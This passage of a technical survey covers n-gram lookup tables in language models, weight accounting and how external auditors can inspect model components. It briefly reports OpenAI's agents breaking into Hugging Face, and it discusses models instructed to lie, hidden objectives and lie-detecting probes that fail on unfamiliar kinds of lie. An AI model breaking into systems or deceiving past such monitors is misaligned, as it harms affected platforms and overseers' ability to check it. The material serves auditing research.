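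That error also bears on the training caveat. Chen and colleagues report that with the tables set to zero, the answers were still well formed but the facts were wrong. This looks quite different from the effect of deleting a super weight, after which the model could hardly predict ordinary text.

### Stored facts or recognised names?

Even so, the removal test can't show exactly what the rows contain. The row for "Pianoplayers" might store the fact that Anthony Burgess wrote the book, or it might only identify the name as a particular novel, leaving the feed-forward parts of later layers to supply the author. Removing the tables would spoil the answer either way, because an ordinary transformer also has to recognise a name before it can recall anything about it.

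Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of tables to sparing the early layers from assembling names, which fits the second possibility at least as well as the first. A better test would train a probe to predict the author from the retrieved vector alone, then test it on books it had not seen. If it failed, while another probe could identify the book, the author would probably be stored in the layers.

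Editing a model's facts at the lookup tables doesn't settle whether the tables store those facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates facts by adding a new vector whenever a chosen n-gram appears, leaving the trained tables unchanged. It stores each update under the exact n-gram because changing a shared row would also affect every other n-gram that uses it. This makes the tables a convenient place to change an answer, but studies of ordinary transformers have already shown that researchers can override a fact at a point where the model doesn't store it.

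### Why would a lookup table improve reasoning?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to what they call effective depth. If a table can identify "Princess of Wales" at layer 2, the next few layers don't have to and can do harder work instead.

They support this with two measurements. In the first, they applied the output embedding to the running vector after every layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. With tables, these early predictions were closer to the final ones, especially in the first few layers. In the second, they compared layers across the two models using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Layer 5 of the model with tables was most similar to about layer 12 of the model with only experts.

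The second measurement used the vectors at the last token of named entities, where tables should help most. It's good evidence that the model recognises names in earlier layers, but it doesn't show that saving those layers caused the five-point gain on BBH.

Tests on long texts provide some separate evidence. The researchers expected attention to have more capacity for distant patterns if tables handled local ones. They stopped training the model with tables early, when its loss matched that of the fully trained model with only experts. They then gave both models the same extra training on long texts. On a test of finding several items in a long text, the model with tables scored 97.0% and the other 84.2%. On following chains of variable assignments, the scores were 87.2% and 77.0%. Because the losses had been matched, it is less likely that the model with tables scored higher simply because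 it was better at everything.

The effective-depth account also predicts that tables should work best near the bottom of the model. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that a single set of tables worked best at layer 2 and that the benefit shrank at higher layers. But the Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) found no such pattern. Adding tables at either layer 2 or layer 25 lowered loss from 1.585 to 1.541. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 45.4 without tables, 47.9 with tables at layer 2 and 47.4 with tables at layer 25. Tables at layer 25 can't reduce the work done by the first 24 layers, so most of the benefit in that model must have another source. One possible source is the extra capacity, since the tables in this test were added without replacing any experts.

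### Do other models show the same gains?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, with an even larger share of weights in tables. Their model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 68.5 billion weights, of which 31.4 billion (46%) are in n-gram tables. Its design is simpler than Engram's because it has no gate and averages the n-gram vectors with the ordinary token vector before the first layer. As a baseline, the researchers trained a model of exactly the same size with extra experts in place of the tables.

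After training on 1.3 trillion tokens, LongCat-Flash-Lite scored higher than the baseline on 9 of 11 benchmarks. The largest gains were again in reasoning and reading. It scored 43.7 on BBH, up from the baseline's 38.5, and 52.4 on the reading test DROP, up from 47.9. It scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 64.0 compared with 64.8. The researchers did not report a removal test, so their results show that tables can be a good use of weights but do not show what the tables hold.

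In the LongCat experiments, tables beat extra experts only if the model already had many experts, because the first few experts lower loss much more than later ones do. In the smallest models, tables stopped being better once they held about half of all the weights. This is close to the Engram study's break-even point of 60% of the spare weights, or about 54% of the total. Wider models benefited more from tables, but the advantage shrank in models with more than 20 of LongCat's double layers, perhaps because the signal from the input fades as later layers add to the running vector.

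Two details show how easily a table's capacity can go to waste. In an early version, the first attention part produced an output about ten times as large as the embedding's and drowned it out. Scaling up the embedding fixed this and lowered loss by 0.02. The size of the table also mattered in an unexpected way. For pairs, the hash function is

row = (last token + V × previous token) mod R

where R is the number of rows. If R is exactly 30V, this simplifies to last token + V × (previous token mod 30). Every pair ending in "the" then has to fit in 30 rows, however many different tokens come before it, while rows for rare tokens sit nearly empty. Liu and colleagues saw the number of shared rows jump whenever R was close to a multiple of V, even if R was prime.

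*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports less favourable results. The Qwen team also replaced experts with tables while keeping the total size fixed. The average column below is the unweighted average of nine benchmarks.

| Share of weights in tables | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.202 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 58.1 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 58.0 |

Loss was lowest with 25% in tables, much as in the Engram study, but the benchmarks didn't improve. BBH scores stayed between 65.4 and 65.7, whereas DeepSeek and Meituan had each seen gains of about five points.

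It isn't clear why the three studies disagree. Length of training can't fully explain it, because the Qwen and LongCat comparisons both used roughly 300 or more tokens per active parameter, while the Engram comparison used about 70. The baselines may differ in how close they were to having enough experts. Two large experiments support the claim that tables are better than experts for reasoning and one goes against it, so a developer shouldn't count on it. The finding that tables lower loss is more secure, since all three studies agree on it.

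When the Qwen team added n-gram lookup tables without removing any experts, scores rose on every benchmark in their comparison. But as the tables grew, changes in loss no longer matched changes in capability. Table size here means the number of n-gram rows divided by the size of the ordinary vocabulary, which is about 250,000 tokens.

| Table size | Loss | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH |
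|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 66.9 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 37.4 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 72.1 | 64.0 | 37.3 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 37.0 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 74.9 | 63.0 | 35.3 |

Maths scores improved most with the smallest table and lost part of that gain with larger ones, while scores on Chinese exams kept rising as the tables grew. This is good evidence that table capacity matters more for some abilities than for others. Lower loss was a poor guide here to which abilities improved.

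The per-layer embeddings in Gemma 4's small models are simpler tables, where each lookup depends on a single token rather than a pair. Google DeepMind presents them as a way to get more from models that run on phones. Its model card doesn't compare these models with versions that lack the tables, so Gemma 4 shows that the design is practical but gives no evidence about what the tables have learned.

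Liu and colleagues tested their own version of per-layer embeddings, in which a token's vector replaces the output of one of the feed-forward matrices. With the same total number of weights, it did worse than n-gram tables at the input. Giving each layer its own n-gram tables worked slightly better, but the advantage mostly disappeared in wider and deeper models.

### Tables that a model hardly uses

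A model trained with a large table can also learn to do almost everything without it. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two Metis-1.6 models, Logos and Praxis, trained with Engram-style tables of 1.77 billion and 0.60 billion weights. By the end of training, the average gate was at most 0.0141, and the tables changed the running vector by less than 0.85% of its size. Removing the tables did almost no harm, so the developers released both models without them, which cut Logos from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes.

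Their explanation is that the first two layers already combine neighbouring tokens, using short convolutions that cover four tokens at a time. By layer 2, where the tables come in, the model has therefore calculated much of what they could have supplied. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has short convolutions before its tables, and it lost 12.9 points on PopQA without the tables. The amount of training and the size of the tables probably matter too.

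Adding a lookup table can also make a model less accurate. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added lookup memory to two existing models and tested them on biology and chemistry. On questions about laboratory protocols, memory raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 46% to 53% and left Qwen3-8B at 60%. When they also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, it scored 60% without memory and 39% with it. When the task was to put the steps of a protocol in order, memory without fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from 39% to 43%. Bi and colleagues suggest that a retrieved association can fill a gap in one answer and distract the model in another. They got better results from a system that turns the memory on or off depending on the question.

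Where factual knowledge sits is therefore partly a design choice. In the 2026 Engram experiment, DeepSeek moved 5.7 billion weights from experts to tables, and factual recall came to depend on the tables even though the total score hardly changed. But Logos and Praxis made little use of their tables, and in every comparison at a fixed total size, loss started to rise again when too many weights went into tables. No one has moved the ability to work with a long, unfamiliar text into a table, and probably no one will, because the number of possible texts of n tokens, Vⁿ, is too large for a table to cover.

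### Are these embedding weights?

Developers don't agree on how to count lookup tables. Some include them in a model's stated size and others list them separately.

| Model | Weights in extra tables | Other weights | Table share | In the stated size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram test model | 5.7B | 21.0B | 21% | Yes |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4B | 37.1B | 46% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51B | 125B | 29% | No |
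| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196B | 552B | 26% | No |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.5B, including the ordinary embedding | 4.5B | 44% | No |

DeepSeek has changed how it reports the weights in lookup tables. Its January paper included them in the total of 26.7 billion, whereas *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 552 billion "backbone" weights and lists the 196 billion in tables separately.

It is reasonable to call the lookup tables embeddings because, like the input embedding, they hold fixed vectors that the model only has to look up. It therefore makes sense to treat the two alike when estimating compute. The matrices W_K and W_V are used only with the tables, but they belong with the transformer layers because they multiply a vector at every position.

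Grouping lookup tables with ordinary embeddings, though, would hide too much about where a capability sits. Ordinary embeddings are a shrinking share of large models, and trained layers can largely make up for a fixed input code. Neither is true of the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which hold a quarter of its weights and account for 70% of its PopQA score. It's clearer to count lookup tables separately from ordinary embeddings and layers, and to say which of the three a claim about "embeddings" covers.

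Some newer designs don't fit even this scheme. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) chooses rows using the model's running vector instead of the tokens. It multiplies the vector by a trained matrix, turns each number in the result into a 1 if it's positive and a 0 otherwise, and groups the digits in fours to get symbols with 16 possible values. Sequences of two or three symbols then give the row number. There are only 16³ = 4,096 possible triples for each group, so every triple can have its own row and the method needs no hashing.

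In models with about 2 billion weights, replacing a quarter of the routed experts with these tables raised the average score on five benchmarks by 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 for Engram, although both versions used slightly more active parameters than the baseline. The rows are stored like an embedding table, but which row the model fetches depends on context and on what earlier layers have computed. In that respect they are closer to the key-value memories in feed-forward layers, and counting them as embeddings would be misleading.

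## Which components should an external auditor inspect?

The best component to inspect depends on what the auditor wants to know. In a study of lie detection, reading one layer's activations helped slightly more than collecting thirty times as much data. An auditor can use the embedding tables alone to find tokens that a model hardly saw in training. In a model with large lookup tables, an auditor who examines only the layers can miss about half of the weights.

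### Who audits models, and what can they see?

External auditors are people outside a company who check its models, or its claims about them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different groups typically have. Independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access, so they can send text to a model and read its answers. Trusted third-party auditors usually have grey-box access, which also includes some of the model's internals. Regulators may have grey-box or white-box access. Only a company's own teams normally have white-box access.

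Many outside assessments are more limited than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most rely on public information and products. Companies that share more usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

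Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a standard mentioned in the code.

| Access | What it lets an evaluator do | Matching standard |
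|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning | Best practice |
| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on chosen data | State of the art |
| White-box | Also see all activations and gradients, and fine-tune towards any chosen objective | More innovative |

Auditors also have limited time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

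Companies limit access mainly to protect trade secrets, private data and security, but also because supervising evaluators takes staff time. The output embedding can reveal a model's width, d. It turns a vector of d numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores lies in the same space of at most d dimensions. Someone who collects more than d lists can work out the width by counting how many are linearly independent. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal architectural details such as width, and that deeper access might let someone recover the embedding layers or even other weights.

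They think companies can manage most of these risks by running the auditor's analyses on their own servers or inviting auditors on site. Even a white-box auditor may then never hold a copy of the weights. Their list of white-box methods covers activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning but doesn't mention reading the weight matrices, so an auditor who wants to compare embedding tables with layers may have to ask for access to the matrices separately.

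### Reading weights and reading activations

A model's weights stay the same for every text, while its activations are the numbers it computes for a given text. Skip connections carry each layer's output to later layers, so an activation in layer 40 may contain a fact that the feed-forward weights in layer 15 supplied. An auditor therefore can't choose which layer's activations to read just from evidence that layer 15 stores the fact.

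To find good places to read a model's activations, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained simple classifiers on eight points inside each layer, in more than 144,000 tests of vision and language models. For language models, a good fixed choice was the output of the normalisation step just before the feed-forward part, 60% of the way through the layers. Picking the best point for each test afterwards improved on the running vector after the last layer, and this fixed choice gave on average 86% of that improvement.

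An auditor who chose where to read by weight count would probably have skipped this point in the model, because normalisation steps have hardly any weights. But the result comes from ordinary classification tasks, and the best place to look for lies or hidden aims may be different.

A structure in a middle layer may also come straight from the input embedding. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compares how Gemma 2 27B represents emotions at layer 31 of 46 with the token vectors in its input table. It measures how closely the pattern of similarities between emotions matches in the two places, where 1 is a perfect match. The input table scored 0.882, close to the average of 0.887 for the first twelve layers. One signal in the study differed, with a correlation of only 0.179 in the table but 0.668 at layer 31.

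An auditor can run the same check with little compute by training a probe on the token vectors alone. If that probe does as well as one trained on layer 31, the layers may not have added much to what the probe detects.

### Three audits with different resources

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more access, data and computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many examples it had and how many parameters it used.

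| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models (24 to 72 billion weights) |
| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
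| Probe size | 500–200,000 parameters | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |

The lowest level of access included only the model's answer. The next added the model's scores or probabilities, and later levels added hidden layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input.

For fairness, the probe had to estimate

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

More access lowered the average error by only 0.01–0.03, while more queries lowered it by 0.04–0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

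In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's answer to another. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing a similar query that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. They measured detection by AUROC:

AUROC = probability that a random manipulated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the score behind the prediction added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it kept information about the original query that later layers lost.

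These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even full access to the hidden layers left many manipulated answers hard to detect. The classifiers also had just three hidden layers and five inputs, so the first layer of a large language model may not be as useful.

### Detecting lies in four language models

The third task used Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise get right. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the hidden instruction.

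The hidden layer nearest the output, 97% of the way through the model, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table shows the average scores with and without that layer nearest the output. The top-left value is approximate because it comes from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | 0.73 | 0.92 |
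| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A probe given one layer's activations from 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With the full set of transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 to its score. If a company will share only one kind of internal data for this sort of audit, one layer's activations are a good choice.

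These findings don't show that the last layers are the best ones to read, because the probe always received the layer nearest the output first. A middle layer could only add what the later one lacked, but on its own it might have scored as well or better. The findings are therefore compatible with Odonnat and colleagues' recommendation to read at 60% depth. A fairer comparison would use a separate probe for each layer.

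The benefit also varied between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. On Mistral, the probe also kept improving with deeper layers, and more data could make up for having no access to hidden layers. A rule based on Gemma alone would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

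### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

All these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on replies from three other situations. In one, a model denied knowing something when the user expressed a harmful intention. In another, under similar pressure, it chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. In the third, it tried to convince someone of the opposite of its established self-description.

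With the most data and full access to hidden layers, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When models changed their answers under pressure, the probes detected it no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. They detected these lies best using token probabilities, and did slightly worse when they also had access to hidden layers.

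With more data, performance on new lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then fell, while performance on familiar lies kept rising. Larger probes helped a little, adding 0.03 on average.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise signs of the hidden instruction to lie. This would explain why Llama's scores fell least in the third situation, where the hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie. An auditor should therefore test a lie detector on several kinds of lie it was not trained on. If it fails these tests, asking for more layers or more of the same transcripts is unlikely to help much.

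### Does access to the weights help?

Goyal and colleagues varied access to activations and left access to weights for future work. They mention a 2025 auditing game, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams had to find a hidden objective in a language model. A team with access to the weights and the training data found it, while a team with only black-box access through an API did not.

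The game is good evidence that black-box access can be too little. It is weaker evidence about the value of weights, because the successful team also had the training data, which may have contained the decisive clues. Repeating the game with three teams, one with only the weights, one with only the data and one with both, would separate the effect of the weights from that of the data.

Access to the weights added nothing in a more recent experiment with much smaller networks. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients, and planted a known relationship in some of them. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to describe what the networks had learned. When it could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. It did as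 well when it could only query a network as when it could also see the weights. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights.

Those networks had at most 20 inputs, so a program could try enough combinations to map their behaviour. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and a dangerous behaviour might appear only after one rare phrase. Still, the experiment suggests that weights may be of little use to an auditor who can't run code on them.

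### What embedding tables reveal on their own

An auditor can answer some questions by inspecting only the embedding tables. The clearest example is finding under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in its training text. They exist because developers usually build the tokeniser from a different set of texts. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may ignore it or write nonsense.

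Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens from the weights. In an untied model, they look for short vectors in the input embedding:

length(t) = √(sum of the squares of the numbers in token t's vector)

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The vector for a token that never appears gets no other updates, so it shrinks towards zero. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its starting value, which is usually also small.

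This doesn't work for a tied model, whose rows change at every step. However, unused tokens are never the right prediction, so training pushes their output vectors in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore average the vectors of tokens they know to be unused, call the result u, and calculate

distance(t) = 1 − cosine similarity between token t's vector and u

Tokens with a small distance are suspect. The researchers took the most suspect 2% and prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

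OLMo v1.7 7B allowed a proper check of the method because its training data is public. The method's scores closely followed how often each token appeared in the data, even for common tokens. In a repetition test of the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% of tokens ranked most suspect.

An auditor can also learn something about the training data from the number of confirmed tokens. Pythia 6.7B had 14, while OLMo had 178 with nearly the same tokeniser. Pythia's developers trained the model on the same collection of text they had used to build the tokeniser, and OLMo's did not.

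Such tokens are still a problem in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could repeat, spell and count the letters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one test on 17.2% of its tokens and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.9%. Land and Bartolo's rates were typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The *GlitchPatch* rates are far higher mainly because counting letters is much harder than repeating a word, so a token that fails isn't necessarily under-trained.

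Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of the failing tokens, averaged over ten models, without changing any weights. They replaced each token with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same text. For example, one model treated "fortawesome", a collection of icons, as a fort-building game until they split the word up. The layers could evidently process most of these strings once they arrived as different vectors, so an auditor who finds such a failure should look first at the token's row in the embedding table. However, splitting words into shorter pieces also makes spelling and counting easier, so some of the fixed tokens may already have had good vectors.

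An open model's embedding table can help audit a closed model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the embeddings of OpenAI's open GPT-oss to choose unusual tokens, then tests them on GPT-5, which has the same tokeniser. GPT-5 could explain some spam phrases from adult websites, which suggests that they were in its training data. A commenter on the post warned that several things affect the length of a token's vector and that ablations would be better evidence.

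The output embedding can also show which tokens a model treats alike. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a matrix, and listed the tokens that scored highest along each direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the tightest group was old English spellings with the long s, which looks like an f. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on many old books. The tokeniser's training text may instead have had many old books while the model's had few. These tokens would then be under-trained, which Land and Bartolo's work suggests would make their output vectors cluster.

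Comparing versions of a model may be more useful. The main directions in Gemma's output embedding were almost identical before and after instruction training, so the new behaviour must have come mostly from changes in the layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some groups of tokens changed from brackets and punctuation to words in several languages. That may exaggerate how much the embedding changed, because many of Qwen's directions are about equally strong, and a slight change in the weights can mix such directions and produce very different lists of tokens.

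### A proposed inspection procedure

The evidence suggests a four-step procedure for an auditor with limited access, but none of the auditing studies above tested it. Goyal and colleagues compared activations from different layers. Land and Bartolo examined embedding tables, as did Miyashita, but neither study compared them with the other weights. A direct test would plant a flaw in either the embeddings or the layers of several models, then give some auditors only the embeddings and others only the layers.

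1. **List the parameters by component.** The auditor asks for separate counts of the input embedding, output embedding, extra lookup tables, attention, feed-forward weights or experts, and normalisation. The list should say whether the model uses weight tying, and include any image or audio encoders. The counts should add up to the stated total. Charnock and colleagues cover training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures in their list of information to share, but not this breakdown. It reveals some of the architecture, but much less than the weights would.

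2. **Match each question to a component.** The table below gives a starting point for six common questions.

3. **Request ablations.** The company can remove a component on its own servers and return the results, so the auditor doesn't need the weights. The auditor should choose the test questions, keep some of them secret until the test, and ask for a control in which the company removes the same number of weights elsewhere. A dishonest company could report results from a different model. Asking for activations from a few randomly chosen questions would make this harder, because it's harder to fake many layers of activations than one answer.

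4. **Compare checkpoints component by component.** When a company updates a model, the auditor can ask for the size of the change in each component c:

   relative change = ‖new weights in c − old weights in c‖ / ‖old weights in c‖

This is better than counting changed weights, since rounding can hide most of the small updates in reinforcement learning. For embedding tables, the company should also list the rows that changed most, because an average over the whole vocabulary can hide changes to a few important rows.

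| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Did the model see certain words in training? | Input and output embeddings |
| Does it know dangerous facts? | Feed-forward weights or experts, and any extra lookup tables |
| Is it lying? | Activations from a late layer and a middle layer |
| Did the company report the model's real answer? | Activations from several layers, including an early one |
| Does it treat two groups differently? | Outputs for a large number of queries |
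| What did an update change? | Every component, old and new |

In the last step, the company can also swap the embedding tables between the old and new models, then test both. Two checkpoints of the same model are usually similar enough for a swap to work. If the new behaviour appears only with the new layers, whichever tables they use, the auditor has good reason to concentrate on the layers.

A parameter list is a single document, and a company can calculate relative changes without running the model. Ablations take longer because the company has to run a full set of tests for each removal. An auditor with only a week should probably get the list first, then request one or two ablations of the largest components relevant to the main question.

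### Three worked cases

The first step matters most when a model has extra lookup tables. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives separate counts for embeddings and layers, and Liu and colleagues give the size of LongCat-Flash-Lite's n-gram tables. The table leaves out Gemma's image and audio encoders and its drafter, a small network that speeds up text generation.

| Model | Ordinary embeddings | Extra lookup tables | Layers | Share missed without the extra tables |
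|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.41B | None | 29.29B | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.40B | 2.34B | 1.87B | 51% |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | Counted with layers | 31.4B | 37.1B | 46% |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether each model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry. In Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, 95% of the text weights are in the layers. The auditor would start with the feed-forward parts, asking the company to remove groups of directions from them and test the model on dangerous facts, harmless facts, and questions about a chemistry text in the prompt. If the model lost the dangerous facts but could still use the text, the feed-forward parts would be a likely source of the knowledge. Skipping the embeddings would leave out 4.6% of the text weights, but checking them for unusual tokens takes little work.

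In Gemma 4 E2B, the layers have only 41% of the text weights, so an auditor who skipped both the ordinary embedding and the extra tables would miss the other 59%. The report's figures imply that the extra tables hold about 255 numbers for each token in each of the model's 35 layers. Because the model looks up these vectors by token, the auditor can find the rows for part of a chemical's name and compare them across checkpoints. A single row can't depend on a whole phrase, so a fact about a long name probably depends on the layers too.

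Google DeepMind hasn't published a removal test for E2B's tables, so an auditor should first ask for the three tests to be repeated with the tables set to zero. Removing Engram-style tables mainly damaged factual recall, which is a reason to expect a similar result here, but those tables are looked up by short sequences of tokens, while E2B's are looked up by single tokens.

LongCat-Flash-Lite is harder to inspect because its hash functions make unrelated n-grams share embedding rows. The auditor can't tell from a row which phrases use it, but the company can work out which rows any given phrase uses. The company could zero only the rows used by a list of chemical names, then repeat the test with equally common harmless names as a control. Since other phrases use the same rows, the auditor should also check whether the model gets worse at unrelated questions.

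The number of active parameters would be a poor guide to how much of LongCat to inspect. The model uses only 2.9 to 4.5 billion weights for each token, or 4–7% of the total, but different texts use different experts and different rows of the tables. An auditor whose inspection of the weights misses the 46% may still detect the effects of those weights by reading activations. The model adds the n-gram vectors to the input before the first layer, so their effects can reach any layer the auditor reads.

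If the company also gave the auditor access to the baseline that Liu and colleagues trained with experts in place of tables, the auditor could ask both models the same chemistry questions. A large difference in their answers would suggest that the tables had changed the model's knowledge of chemistry. Similar answers would not show where each model stores that knowledge.

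## When does localisation mislead an auditor?

Removing a component may do little harm even when a model normally relies on it, because other components can make up for the loss. In one small model, removing three attention heads that supply the right answer to a simple question reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by only 11%. An auditor can also go wrong when the same table is used for both input and output embeddings, when software around the model supplies part of an ability, or when the evidence comes from a different model.

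### Other components can make up for a removal

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts to measure the importance of each layer of a language model with 7 billion weights. They measured it in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, because later layers also lose the information they normally get from the replaced layer.

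When researchers removed one attention layer, later layers partly compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that directly adds 10 points would therefore seem to add only about 3 if an auditor measured its contribution by removing it.

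Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the removed head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has recovered 60% of the loss. Self-repair appeared in several model families, though very unevenly. The rest of the model seemed to compensate almost completely for the removal of some heads. Even for a single head, the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

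Normalisation may account for 30% of the repair. Just before the output embedding, the model divides the running vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and everything else ends up slightly larger. If the divisor falls by 2%, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3. The size of this effect depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head in Pythia 160M, setting the output to zero reduced the divisor on every token examined, while substituting the head's output from other text reduced it on 91% of tokens. A company that reports an ablation should therefore say what it put in the component's place.

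The 11% figure comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing the three main heads that supply the name lowered the margin between the right and wrong names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

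To find backups, they measured the effect of removing each head twice:

growth = effect after the main heads are gone − effect in the intact model

They then removed the main heads and held the eight heads with the most growth at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. This is good evidence that the selected heads did much of the compensating.

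### Do backups switch on, or were they working all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the true-or-false signal in these neurons by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1), through no signal (λ = 0), to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component supported the right answer:

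support = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ is a fixed slope for that component. If γ is negative, the component gives more support as the main signal gets weaker. Many such components oppose the right answer in the intact model, so part of the apparent repair is a weakening of this opposition. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, whereas a component that switched on at some threshold would give a bent line.

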